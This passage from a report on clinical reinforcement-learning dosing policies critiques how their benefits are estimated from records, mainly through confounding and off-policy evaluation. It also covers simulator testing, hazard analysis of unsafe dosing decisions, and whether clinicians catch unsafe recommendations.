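The study's effective sample size of 94 is far below Rhee's minimum of 10 per cent of patients. The policy often recommended an anticoagulant without a statin, a regimen that clinicians had chosen for only 2.5 per cent of patients, so the few patients whose treatment matched the recommendation had very large weights. With so small an effective sample, importance sampling could not serve as an independent check. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055 under the standard reward, eight times the gain being checked.

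Some studies skip separate evaluation and report the values that the learning algorithm assigned to its own choices. In about 450 training runs, these values were 5 to 131 times as large as estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest predicted value tends to pick treatments whose value it has overestimated, so a study that reports only these predictions has not measured a benefit.

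The correction can remove only the severity that the registry recorded, and it may also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates that loss at up to 27 per cent. Restoring that much would raise the gain found when only the final score is corrected from 0.0033 to 0.0045. The corrected three-month reward, as defined, also drops the penalty for death and the bonus for recovery, so it differs from the original in more than its adjustment for severity. Severity is still the likelier explanation, because the gain also disappeared with the one-year rewards, which had neither term. Rhee also retrained the policy for each reward, and the retrained policy seems to have stayed closer to the clinicians' choices, which would shrink any gain. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the original gain of +0.0101, but it does not prove that no policy could improve on current care.

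### When patients who matched the advice did better

A simpler argument compares patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations with those whose treatment did not. Komorowski and colleagues used it for the AI Clinician, and it remains popular. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* reports that outcomes were worse the more anaesthetists' ventilation differed from the model's, and the editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* describes the same pattern for fluids in sepsis.

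This comparison can mislead because patients were not assigned to treatment that agreed or disagreed with the policy. In the table above, a policy of never giving the drug would pass this test, because 16 per cent of the patients who matched it died, against 34 per cent of the others. More generally, patients who recover smoothly tend to get ordinary doses, which a policy trained on ordinary care will usually recommend, while patients with unusual complications get unusual treatment and often do badly.

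#### Ventilator settings

Researchers in Seoul and the United States published VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) summarises the results. The developers trained the system on 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others at the Seoul hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care more closely resembled the recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo, after weighting for recorded differences.

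Those differences are large, and the larger one comes from the smaller group. Nonalgorithmic points out that agreement may be more common in patients who were easier to manage, and that clinicians may have chosen a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly. The choice of outcome also matters, because studies usually assign zero ventilator-free days to patients who die, so a few more deaths among the hardest cases can move the average by days. VentPilot also learned from intensivists' preferences, so patients whose treatment agreed with it may have had an experienced intensivist at the bedside, whose other decisions also helped them.

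#### Warfarin

Warfarin prevents clots, but the right dose varies widely between patients and changes over time. Doctors adjust it using a blood test, the INR, and aim for a result between 2 and 3. In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024) used the records of 28,232 patients from four large trials. They trained a dosing policy on three trials and tested it on 5,730 patients in the fourth. The trials randomised patients between warfarin and newer drugs but did not randomise the warfarin dose, so the dosing data are as open to confounding as ordinary medical records.

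The researchers compared treatment centres, adjusting for features of the patients, centres and countries. Each 10 per cent increase in a centre's agreement with the policy was associated with a 6.78 per cent improvement in time within the target range and an 11 per cent lower hazard of stroke, other clots or major bleeding (hazard ratio 0.89, 95 per cent interval 0.81 to 1.00).

The same analysis, applied to a short dosing rule that uses only the latest INR, gave 6.10 per cent and a hazard ratio of 0.90. The learned policy therefore showed almost no advantage over this rule, which is more informative than the headline result.

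In both associations, good INR control may cause some of the agreement as well as result from it. The rule advises no change whenever the INR is between 2 and 3. If a patient stays in range for other reasons, such as taking the tablets reliably and eating a steady diet, the doctor leaves the dose alone and the records show agreement. The learned policy, which earned a reward for every day in range, probably gives similar advice. Centres that follow dosing rules may also be better at reminding patients about tests and spotting drug interactions. Averages over centres can mislead in other ways too. Across the stroke registry's 20 hospitals, the policy's apparent gain was larger where doctors agreed with it less (a correlation of −0.50), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 once Rhee removed severity from the reward.

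#### Vasopressin in septic shock

The most thorough study of this kind concerns vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors may add to noradrenaline. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients in California to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of these patients, while clinicians had given it to 31 per cent. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of noradrenaline. When the clinicians' action matched the policy's, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

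Few patients received vasopressin when the policy advised it. Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the policy and the clinicians chose the drug, only 338 (14 per cent) got it in the recommended hour. Much of the agreement between the policy and the clinicians probably comes from hours in which neither would have started it.

The patients who got vasopressin early may also have been less ill. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that survival depends on how ill patients are when the drug is started, not on the exact timing. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded severity, but their data lacked the source of infection and when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, adds that the data also lacked heart ultrasound and the speed at which colour returns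 to pressed skin, both of which can influence the decision to start the drug. The study's researchers acknowledge that early vasopressin may also be a sign of a more attentive team.

The reported E-value of 1.46 reflects the size of the effect, and a reader can reproduce it. Because death was common, the usual approximation takes the square root of the inverted odds ratio, √(1 ÷ 0.81) = 1.11, and the E-value formula then gives 1.46. The same calculation for the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27. An unrecorded factor associated with 27 per cent increases in both agreement with the policy and the chance of survival could therefore make the result compatible with no effect, and a well-controlled infection could plausibly be such a factor.

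The researchers also ran *falsification tests*, which look for an association where none should exist. One checked whether agreement with the policy predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, and it did not. But sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd blocks than in even ones, so this test would not detect confounding by severity. The second, more useful test checked agreement with an arbitrary rule, starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, and found no reduction in deaths.

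The association was no longer statistically significant in analyses that used two-hour time steps or equal weights in the reward. Agreement with the policy was also associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47), which seems too large an effect for the timing of one drug. According to The Bottom Line, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney function. Those trials did not test timing tailored to each patient, so they do not refute the policy, but they make an effect of that size hard to believe.

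CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* is an example of an association being reported as a benefit. Its headline presents lower mortality as an effect of the drug's timing, although a critical-care physician explains in the article that the study does not show the algorithm to be better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

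### Moving to another hospital or department

Even a real benefit may not carry over to another site, because a policy learns from one group of patients and one set of local treatment habits, and both vary between sites.

In the vasopressin data, Californian clinicians typically added the drug at a noradrenaline dose of 0.14 micrograms per kg per minute, and clinicians in the Pennsylvanian hospitals at 0.6. The policy, trained in California, recommended adding it at 0.2 in Pennsylvania. That threshold may be better, or it may only reflect Californian practice. The databases also recorded 1 per cent of the Boston patients as on a ventilator when shock began, and 57 per cent of the Pennsylvanian patients. A gap this wide is more likely to come from how each database defines ventilation than from a difference between patients, but the policy would treat it as a real difference.

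Warfarin requirements differ between patient groups. In *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025) report averages of 5.7 mg a day for African Americans, 5.1 for Europeans and 3.4 for Asians. A model that predicts the daily dose could therefore give too little to one group or too much to another. A policy that adjusts the existing dose after each INR, like the one by Petch and colleagues, should be less vulnerable because the test shows how the patient responded. Fülöp and colleagues also describe a dose-prediction model with an average error of 1.0 mg where it was developed, compared with 1.3 mg for doctors. On patients from elsewhere, the model and the doctors both had an average error of 1.8 mg.

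Moving a system from intensive care to the emergency department changes the treatment decision. Intensive-care records leave out patients who improved after a litre of fluid and went to an ordinary ward, so they cannot show which emergency patients need no further treatment. In the first hour there may also be no earlier laboratory results, which leaves software that fills gaps with the last known value nothing to use. Developers should treat the emergency department as a new use that needs its own evidence, even within the same hospital.

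Practice also changes over time. Rhee trained a policy on stroke patients treated before a 2018 guideline change and found that it agreed with the doctors of later patients 65.4 per cent of the time, which he takes as confirmation that practice had shifted. But a policy trained on the later patients agreed with their doctors about as often, 62 per cent of the time in the acute phase and 71 per cent at discharge. Low agreement with an old policy is therefore weak evidence of a change in practice until the analyst has compared it with the agreement a new policy achieves.

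### What the remedies cost

The easiest step is to ask clinicians, before any modelling, why they start, raise or withhold the drug, and to check whether the records contain each reason. Free-text notes or orders for comfort care can supply some of the missing reasons. For others, staff must find time to enter new information for months.

For reasons that stay hidden, an analyst can calculate *sensitivity bounds*. In the invented hospital without severity data, every patient seems to have had even odds of receiving the drug. Suppose hidden reasons could have raised or lowered those odds by a factor of up to Γ. The worst possible mortality if nobody received the drug is then

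80Γ ÷ (80Γ + 420),

where 80 and 420 are the untreated patients who died and survived. With Γ = 1, this gives the naive 16 per cent. At Γ = 1.75 it reaches 25 per cent, the current mortality, and the apparent benefit is no longer certain. The true factor in that hospital was 4. Clinicians have to judge what factor is plausible for a given drug, and the bounds soon become too wide for long courses of treatment. A factor of 1.5 at each of 14 decisions compounds to almost 300.

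Testing a policy on later patients and at other hospitals reveals when it depends on local habits or on how one database defines its columns. This requires data agreements, months of matching variables and enough patients at each site. It doesn't remove confounding by indication, because doctors nearly everywhere give more vasopressors to sicker patients. A result that repeats in four databases may therefore reflect the same bias in each.

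Differences between hospitals can serve as a natural experiment if similar patients get different treatment only because of where they live. Rhee tried this with each hospital's rate of anticoagulant prescribing. But the patients being compared differed significantly on 10 of 28 checks, so which hospital a patient went to could not be treated as random.

Before trusting an evaluation method on a new policy, the analyst can run a stronger test by checking whether it gives the right answer on the same records for a treatment whose effect is already known from randomised trials. A doubly robust analysis of the stroke registry would fail this test. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form, it linked anticoagulants to 1.0 percentage point more recurrent strokes, although doctors prescribe these drugs because they prevent strokes. The treated patients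 had had more severe strokes to begin with, and only 527 untreated patients were available for comparison. Rhee rightly rejects the finding as probable confounding by indication, but nobody would have known to reject it if the drug had been new.

This check requires a suitable trial, and few dosing questions have one. Trials also tend to exclude the frailest patients and to compare fixed regimens, while a learned policy varies the dose from hour to hour. Reproducing a trial's result is therefore evidence that the records and the method are reliable, but it doesn't test the policy's own recommendations.

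## Searching for hazards before any patient is exposed

A policy that helps patients on average can still recommend a dangerous dose for some of them. Developers have two main ways to find such doses before anyone receives one. They can test the policy on simulated patients, or they can list the situations in which treatment could injure someone and count how often the policy makes the wrong choice in them.

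### How researchers build a simulated patient

A simulated patient is a set of equations for what the body does with a drug. Pétermann, Rigamonti and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System*, used a very simple one for imatinib, a leukaemia drug taken as tablets. It treats the body as a single container of V litres and assumes that the body clears the drug from CL of those litres every hour. Once a tablet has been absorbed, the concentration C changes at the rate

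dC/dt = −(CL ÷ V) × C,

so it halves every 0.693 × V ÷ CL hours. The typical values, 365 litres and 11 litres per hour, give a half-life of 23 hours. On 400 mg a day, a typical patient's average concentration is 400 ÷ 24 ÷ 11, or about 1.5 mg per litre.

Researchers calibrate such a model by choosing the values that best fit real patients' blood tests. They also estimate how much these values vary between people. For imatinib, the variation was 33 per cent for clearance and 58 per cent for volume. Drawing values at random from the resulting distributions creates each virtual patient. A virtual patient whose clearance is a third above typical would average only 1.1 mg per litre on the same tablets. Researchers then add random error to each simulated blood test (34 per cent here), because dosing software never receives the true concentration.

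The best-known simulator, UVA/Padova, was developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua for type 1 diabetes and is far more elaborate. It has 13 differential equations and describes each virtual patient with 36 parameters, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. The equations follow a meal through the stomach and gut, and track glucose and insulin in the body. Researchers calibrated the 2017 version with meals containing three chemical tracers, which help show how much sugar the body absorbed from food and how much the liver released. The full virtual population has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

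To test a controller, developers connect it in a loop with a virtual patient, a simulated glucose sensor and a simulated pump. Simulating a day of treatment takes under two seconds, so they can try thousands of days, including some with doses that would be unethical to give a real patient. They can also see what happened to each virtual patient, which is how Frost and colleagues could tell that estimates from windowed records were too optimistic.

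A policy can also learn in a simulator. In *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* (2025), De Carlo, Tosca and Magni trained policies to dose givinostat, an experimental drug for a blood cancer that produces too many blood cells. A single policy for all patients brought blood counts into range in 77 per cent of simulated patients, compared with 83 per cent for the protocol of a planned clinical trial. Policies trained separately for each patient reached 93 per cent and caused no severe toxicity. However, each of these policies was trained on a model of the patient it then treated, and doctors don't have such a model at a patient's first appointment.

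### What US acceptance of the diabetes simulator covers

According to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. A later study, *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, reports that the accepted uses also include certain insulin analogues and glucose sensors. Developers with good simulated results can therefore move to human studies without testing on animals first.

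The acceptance does not mean that any particular controller is safe, and it does not replace trials in people. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and stability, and for ruling out poor designs. The acceptance concerns people with type 1 diabetes, who usually take insulin under the skin. Intensive-care patients on an insulin drip receive it directly into a vein, and many have high glucose because of severe illness, so dosing policies for them need other evidence.

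Developers often use a copy or a small part of the simulator. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026), for example, reports tests of a reinforcement-learned insulin controller on 20 virtual patients in an open-source version. A validator should check that the copy reproduces the original's results and that the sample of patients is large enough. If a fault affects one patient in 50, a random sample of 20 has a 67 per cent chance of including no affected patient.

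The version that the FDA accepted in 2008 underestimated low blood glucose, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, so it would tend to make a controller look safer than it was. The 2013 revision changed how insulin acts at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that both versions still produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and dinner. The 2017 version added daily variation in insulin sensitivity, but some researchers kept using a commercial version without it. The simulator also omits exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*.

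Much of what goes wrong in hospital happens in a simulation only if the tester adds it. An infection can make a patient need more insulin within hours, so the tester has to lower the virtual patient's insulin sensitivity partway through the run. The tester also writes the meal schedule, and to simulate a missed meal has to include a dose of insulin for food that never arrives. The sensor models produce ordinary errors such as drift, but a contaminated blood sample or a sensor stuck at one value needs its own test.

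Human behaviour requires a separate model. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* includes one for how people with diabetes check their glucose and decide on treatment. A hospital version would need to simulate nurses who check late, leave a pump off after a scan or follow only half of a recommendation. It should also make these events occur together, since a late check matters most when the previous reading was false.

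### Better on average, worse for some

Pétermann and colleagues used their imatinib model to test dosing software that combines the model with fixed rules. The software did not learn by reinforcement, but the same test would suit a learned policy. The researchers simulated 60 patients and gave 45 of them a blood sample with a complication, such as a wrong sampling time, a swapped day and month or a wrongly recorded dose. The software and an experienced pharmacist then separately adjusted the doses to keep the lowest concentration between doses at 1,100–2,000 ng/mL.

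| Patients | Software | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| On target before | 13 | 13 |
| On target afterwards | 33 | 22 |
| Brought onto target | 25 | 10 |
| Already on target, dose changed, stayed on target | 7 | 0 |
| Already on target, then left it | 5 | 1 |

The software changed the dose for 11 of the 13 patients who were already in the target range, while the pharmacist changed none. Five of the 13 left the range under the software, four of them because of its advice. The fifth had no dose change, but the drug was still slowly accumulating, and the same patient also left the range under the pharmacist.

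The difference between five patients and one could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and a concentration outside the range is not itself an injury. Even so, the software intervened far more often, which gave it more chances to help and to harm. A hospital that compared only the totals of 33 and 22 would not notice the harm. The four cases each involved a different kind of sample problem, so there is no sign of a single fault that the developers could fix.

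The simulation also favoured the software, because the software calculated doses with the same model that generated the patients. Every recommendation took effect automatically, so no doctor could reject a bad one. With real patients, the model would fit less well, but a doctor might stop some of the unnecessary changes.

#### Safety measured over the whole course

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, the sepsis benchmark mentioned earlier for its SOFA-based reward, measure safety separately from effectiveness. They built individual simulators from the records of 770 patients and tested policies on 70 of them for 96 simulated hours. Their main safety limit is a lactate level of 4 mmol/L, and they report four measures:

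- the percentage of time below the limit
- the number of hours at or above it
- the highest lactate level
- the excess over the limit, added up over time, so that three hours at 6 mmol/L count as 6.

The policies ranked differently on effectiveness and safety. The policy with the lowest average SOFA score (5.4) left patients above the lactate limit for an average of 9.3 hours, compared with 2.2 hours for a policy with a slightly worse score (5.7). Both were trained on the individual patient's simulator, like De Carlo and colleagues' most successful policies.

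Adding a safety constraint during training did not reliably help policies shared by all patients. With one algorithm, time above the lactate limit rose from 6.6 to 10.2 hours when the policy chose when to make decisions. With another algorithm and fixed decision intervals, it fell from 10.0 to 8.9 hours. The constraint counted violations only at decision times, which could be up to 36 hours apart, so a policy could satisfy it even if lactate was high in between. The differences may also be due to chance, because each policy had only one training run and a few patients with high initial lactate dominate the averages.

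In a second version of the benchmark, for low blood pressure, the target was 65–80 mmHg. Under one shared policy, pressure averaged 75 mmHg across ten test patients but was below 65 mmHg for 46 per cent of the time. The average fell within the target range because very high pressures offset the low ones.

A simulator can also hide a hazard because of how its builders wrote the equations. In MedGym's basic sepsis equations, fluid raises blood oxygen and lowers lactate, and no term represents fluid building up in the lungs. A neural network fitted to each patient's record can correct the equations, but only if that patient's record shows the harm. A policy that gives too much fluid may therefore look safer in this simulator than it would be at the bedside. (The low-blood-pressure version does include congestion.)

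Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each record shows the patient's response only to the treatment actually given. They describe MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not a validated copy of real patients. They switched off simulated measurement noise in all their reported experiments, so the results cannot show how the policies respond to a faulty reading.

### From a hazard to a testable requirement

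Hazard analysis starts from the injury and works back to the decision that could cause it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for doing this with learned software. Its six stages cover the scope of the analysis, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The first two stages might go as follows for a sepsis policy.

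1. Clinicians and engineers list the hazards of the whole system, including its staff, pumps and displays. One hazard is low blood pressure that nobody treats.
2. They trace how the software could contribute. The policy recommends no drug, a busy doctor accepts, the pressure stays low and the kidneys suffer.
3. They decide how much of the risk the learned part must control. An independent check by a nurse may reduce its share, but the guidance advises them to allow for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.
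4. They turn that share into something they can test. For example, when mean blood pressure is below 55 mmHg, the policy must not recommend zero vasopressor with almost no fluid. A second requirement might be that this still holds when the latest pressure reading is an hour old.
5. Experts review the requirements, or test them in a simulator, to see whether meeting them would prevent the hazard.

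The later stages produce the evidence that the policy meets the requirements. Each stage ends with a written argument that links its evidence to a claim, and together these arguments form the *safety case* for the learned part. A reviewer can challenge a particular link, for instance by asking why the limit is 55 mmHg or whether the test patients resemble those in the hospital. The process called for 34 items of evidence when *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians.

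AMLAS assumes that the overall system's safety requirements are correct, and engineers have to justify them elsewhere. If nobody thought of a hazard, the safety case can look complete without covering it. The guidance also mainly covers software that learns from labelled examples, such as images marked "cancer" or "no cancer". In dosing, no label gives the correct action, and a series of individually reasonable doses can add up to an overdose.

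*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for reinforcement learning. It asks developers to judge sequences of actions, and has an independent team run the final tests using a plan the developers cannot see. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of trials and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

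In 500 random trials the vehicle succeeded 60.8 per cent of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. When the independent team started it close to an obstacle, success fell to 57.6 per cent and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so it failed both requirements. The dosing equivalent is to start simulated patients close to danger, for example with a glucose of 80 mg/dL that is falling quickly. (Even the random trials did not prove that the vehicle met the second requirement, because an average of 15.5 steps can include many trips of more than 20.)

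### Four unsafe decisions in sepsis

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. The researchers, who included some of the system's developers, used expert opinion and published studies to define four decisions that would usually be dangerous, namely giving too little or too much of each of the system's two treatments.

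The definitions use mean blood pressure and *central venous pressure*, both in mmHg. Central venous pressure is measured in a large vein near the heart and roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
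| B. Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
| D. Blood pressure at least 75, over 10 litres of surplus fluid, central venous pressure at least 15 | Highest fluid dose, above 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Festor and colleagues then compared the clinicians' decisions with the AI Clinician's recommendations for the same patients. Because no threshold for low or high blood pressure is universally accepted, they repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The AI made fewer unsafe choices in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant. Their test treated all decisions as independent, although each patient contributed many, so it overstates the certainty of the differences.

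Next they changed the reward so that every decision in the training records that matched one of the four scenarios carried a penalty of 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error. They trained a new policy with this reward and counted again.

| | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Share | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 6.6% fewer |
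| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 11.9% fewer |

(The clinicians' four counts in the first table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total here. Some decisions fit two scenarios, but a difference of exactly 1,000 could also be a misprint.)

#### What the penalty did not prevent

Retraining removed 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe recommendations, or about 6 per cent. The algorithm can still make an unsafe recommendation if it expects the benefit to outweigh the penalty. If survival and death were still worth +100 and −100, as in the original AI Clinician, any expected rise in survival of more than 15 percentage points would outweigh a 30-point penalty. An algorithm can easily overestimate a benefit by that much when the records contain few similar patients.

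How the software groups patients may also limit what a penalty can do. The original AI Clinician gave the same recommendation to everyone in a cluster, and a cluster can include patients with pressures of both 50 and 60. If the retrained version did the same, it could not treat the patient at 50 without also treating the patient at 60. Only a limit outside the policy, applied to each patient's actual pressure, can forbid the decision.

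The counts also come from situations that arose under the clinicians' care. They show what the AI would recommend once a patient's pressure had fallen below 55, but not how often pressures would fall that low if the AI had been choosing the doses all along. A simulator could help estimate that frequency.

#### Unsafe decisions that may have been right

Clinicians gave little or no treatment in more than half of the decisions at a blood pressure below 55, which is too often for negligence to be a convincing explanation. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have lower organ-failure scores and lactate, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. The data probably also included some dying patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment, despite efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors may deliberately keep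 pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages.

The records do not contain these reasons, so the new reward penalised good decisions along with bad ones. The retrained policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. This may help patients whose low blood pressure had gone untreated, but it exposes others to a drug they did not need. A fall in the count therefore shows that the policy follows the four rules more closely. Whether patients would be safer depends on how many of the labelled decisions were really mistakes, which someone would have to check by reading a sample of the notes.

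#### Are the policy values credible?

Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's value from the records. They report medians of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. They conclude that the penalty improved safety without significantly compromising performance.

The main text describes the reward as positive for survival and negative for death, without giving numbers. If the reward kept the original scale of +100 and −100, the clinicians' value of 0 would mean that about half of their patients died. Recorded hospital mortality in the 2018 test of the AI Clinician was 16.4 per cent, and deaths after discharge are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The estimate therefore does not appear to match the clinicians' actual results.

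The value of 99.5 is no more believable. Without discounting, it implies that one patient in 400 would die. With the original discount, the maximum for a typical patient is about 86.5 points, and both AI policies would score above it. The middle half of the 2,000 resampled estimates for the original policy were also all 99.5, which may mean that the estimate depends on a few patients who all survived.

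If the researchers used a different scale, a reader cannot convert the values into survival rates. The fall from 99.5 to 90 is also hard to interpret, because the retrained policy's value includes the new penalties, as Festor and colleagues point out. The counts of unsafe decisions do not depend on any of these estimates, so they remain the useful result. The claim that retraining preserved the policy's benefit still needs evidence. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and they left deployment testing, the last stage of AMLAS, for later work.

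### Writing scenarios for another drug

The sepsis scenarios provide a template for other drugs. For each drug, clinicians describe one patient for whom a higher dose would clearly be dangerous and another for whom a lower dose would be. They then add situations in which the danger comes from a trend, a recent event or a false reading. A first list for an insulin drip in intensive care might look like the one below, but its numbers are only illustrations, and the hospital's own clinicians would have to set them.

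| Situation | Unsafe decision | Possible good reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose below 70 mg/dL | Continue insulin | The patient is receiving insulin with glucose to lower a dangerous potassium level |
| Glucose 70–110 and down by more than 50 in an hour | Keep or raise the rate | A nurse has just given glucose |
| Tube feeding stopped in the past hour | Keep the rate unchanged | The pause will last only a few minutes |
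| Glucose above 250 on two consecutive checks | Keep or lower the rate | A recent increase has not yet taken effect |
| Type 1 diabetes, no insulin for two hours | Leave the pump off | The patient has received long-acting insulin by injection |
| Glucose up by more than 150 in half an hour | Raise the rate before repeating the test | A second device has already confirmed the reading |

Developers can use the right-hand column to identify the facts the software needs. If the records do not show when feeding stopped, the policy cannot respond to the change, and adding a penalty to the reward will not fix this. Some rows can also conflict. A patient with type 1 diabetes and a glucose of 65 needs insulin stopped now but restarted soon, so the test has to follow the policy over several decisions.

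Heparin, a drug that prevents clots, needs other scenarios because a patient can bleed even when the blood test used to adjust the dose is in range. The tester could check whether the policy continues the infusion shortly before surgery, or raises it after the platelet count has halved, which can be a sign of a dangerous reaction to the drug. Too little heparin is also a hazard for a patient with a new clot in the lungs. The blood test takes hours to reflect a dose change, so the tester should check whether the policy raises the dose again before the first increase has had its full effect. A sample drawn from the line that carries the heparin can give a falsely high result, which may lead the policy to cut a correct dose.

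People outside the development team should write some of the scenarios and keep them from the developers until the final test. They should vary each threshold, start simulated patients just short of danger, and read the notes of real patients whose clinicians made the "unsafe" choice. The report should count affected patients as well as decisions, since 100 unsafe recommendations could involve 100 people or one. If the count is zero, the report must also state how many patients were in the situation. If none of 300 such patients received an unsafe recommendation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or about 10 per cent if there were only 30 patients.

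## Testing whether clinicians catch unsafe recommendations

Most approvals and hospital policies for advisory software assume that a clinician will reject a bad dose. To do so, the clinician has to notice that the dose is wrong for this patient. They also have to know a better dose, which is hard in sepsis because experts disagree about the right one. They need time to check, and they must be willing to overrule the software, perhaps while a colleague urges them to accept the dose.

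Automation bias can keep clinicians from catching unsafe recommendations. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) distinguish *omission errors*, in which clinicians miss a problem because the software did not flag it, from *commission errors*, in which they act on wrong advice. Dosing software can cause both, for example by leaving an insulin rate unchanged while glucose falls, or by tripling the rate after a false reading.

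### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) took 38 intensive-care doctors through a simulated ward round in London. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw a recommendation on a screen and chose again. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They had written all six recommendations themselves and made two unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses like those in the earlier sepsis scenarios.

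The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92 per cent, which also counts doctors who asked for senior help but did not stop the recommendation. Such requests are weak evidence that a doctor had spotted the danger, because doctors asked for help in 40 per cent of cases before seeing any recommendation. The figure rose to 57 per cent after unsafe recommendations, so some doctors were reacting to them. On a real ward, a request protects the patient only if a senior doctor answers in time.

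In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both with less than five years' experience in intensive care, accepted an unsafe recommendation they had first rejected. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and a trusted colleague might be more persuasive than a researcher following a script.

The errors were easier to catch in the experiment than they would be in practice. They were deliberately extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the catch rate. The doctors had no time pressure and had already committed to a dose of their own. They also had to answer a direct question about stopping the treatment, which they would not be asked on an ordinary shift.

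Even doctors who reject a recommendation may be influenced by it. Doctors changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice, and 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe recommendations were further from what the doctors had planned, so the doctors had more room to shift towards them. As a fraction of that distance, the change did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

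### What explanations did

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) describe how a doctor who sees unsafe advice is supposed to read the explanation, find a flaw in it or nothing that would justify the dose, and reject the advice.

They looked for signs of this by tracking the eye movements of 19 doctors in the same simulation. The screen showed four explanations next to each recommendation: how much better the software rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most influential patient measurements, and the three most influential examples from the training data.

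The doctors looked at the screen 37 per cent more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations against 704). There was no clear increase in fixations on the explanations, which averaged 94 each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart or monitor after unsafe advice, so there was little sign that they went back to check the patient.

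This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The rise from 75 to 94 is still a 25 per cent increase, and the study had too few doctors to tell whether it was real. The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so they could not indicate which dose was unsafe.

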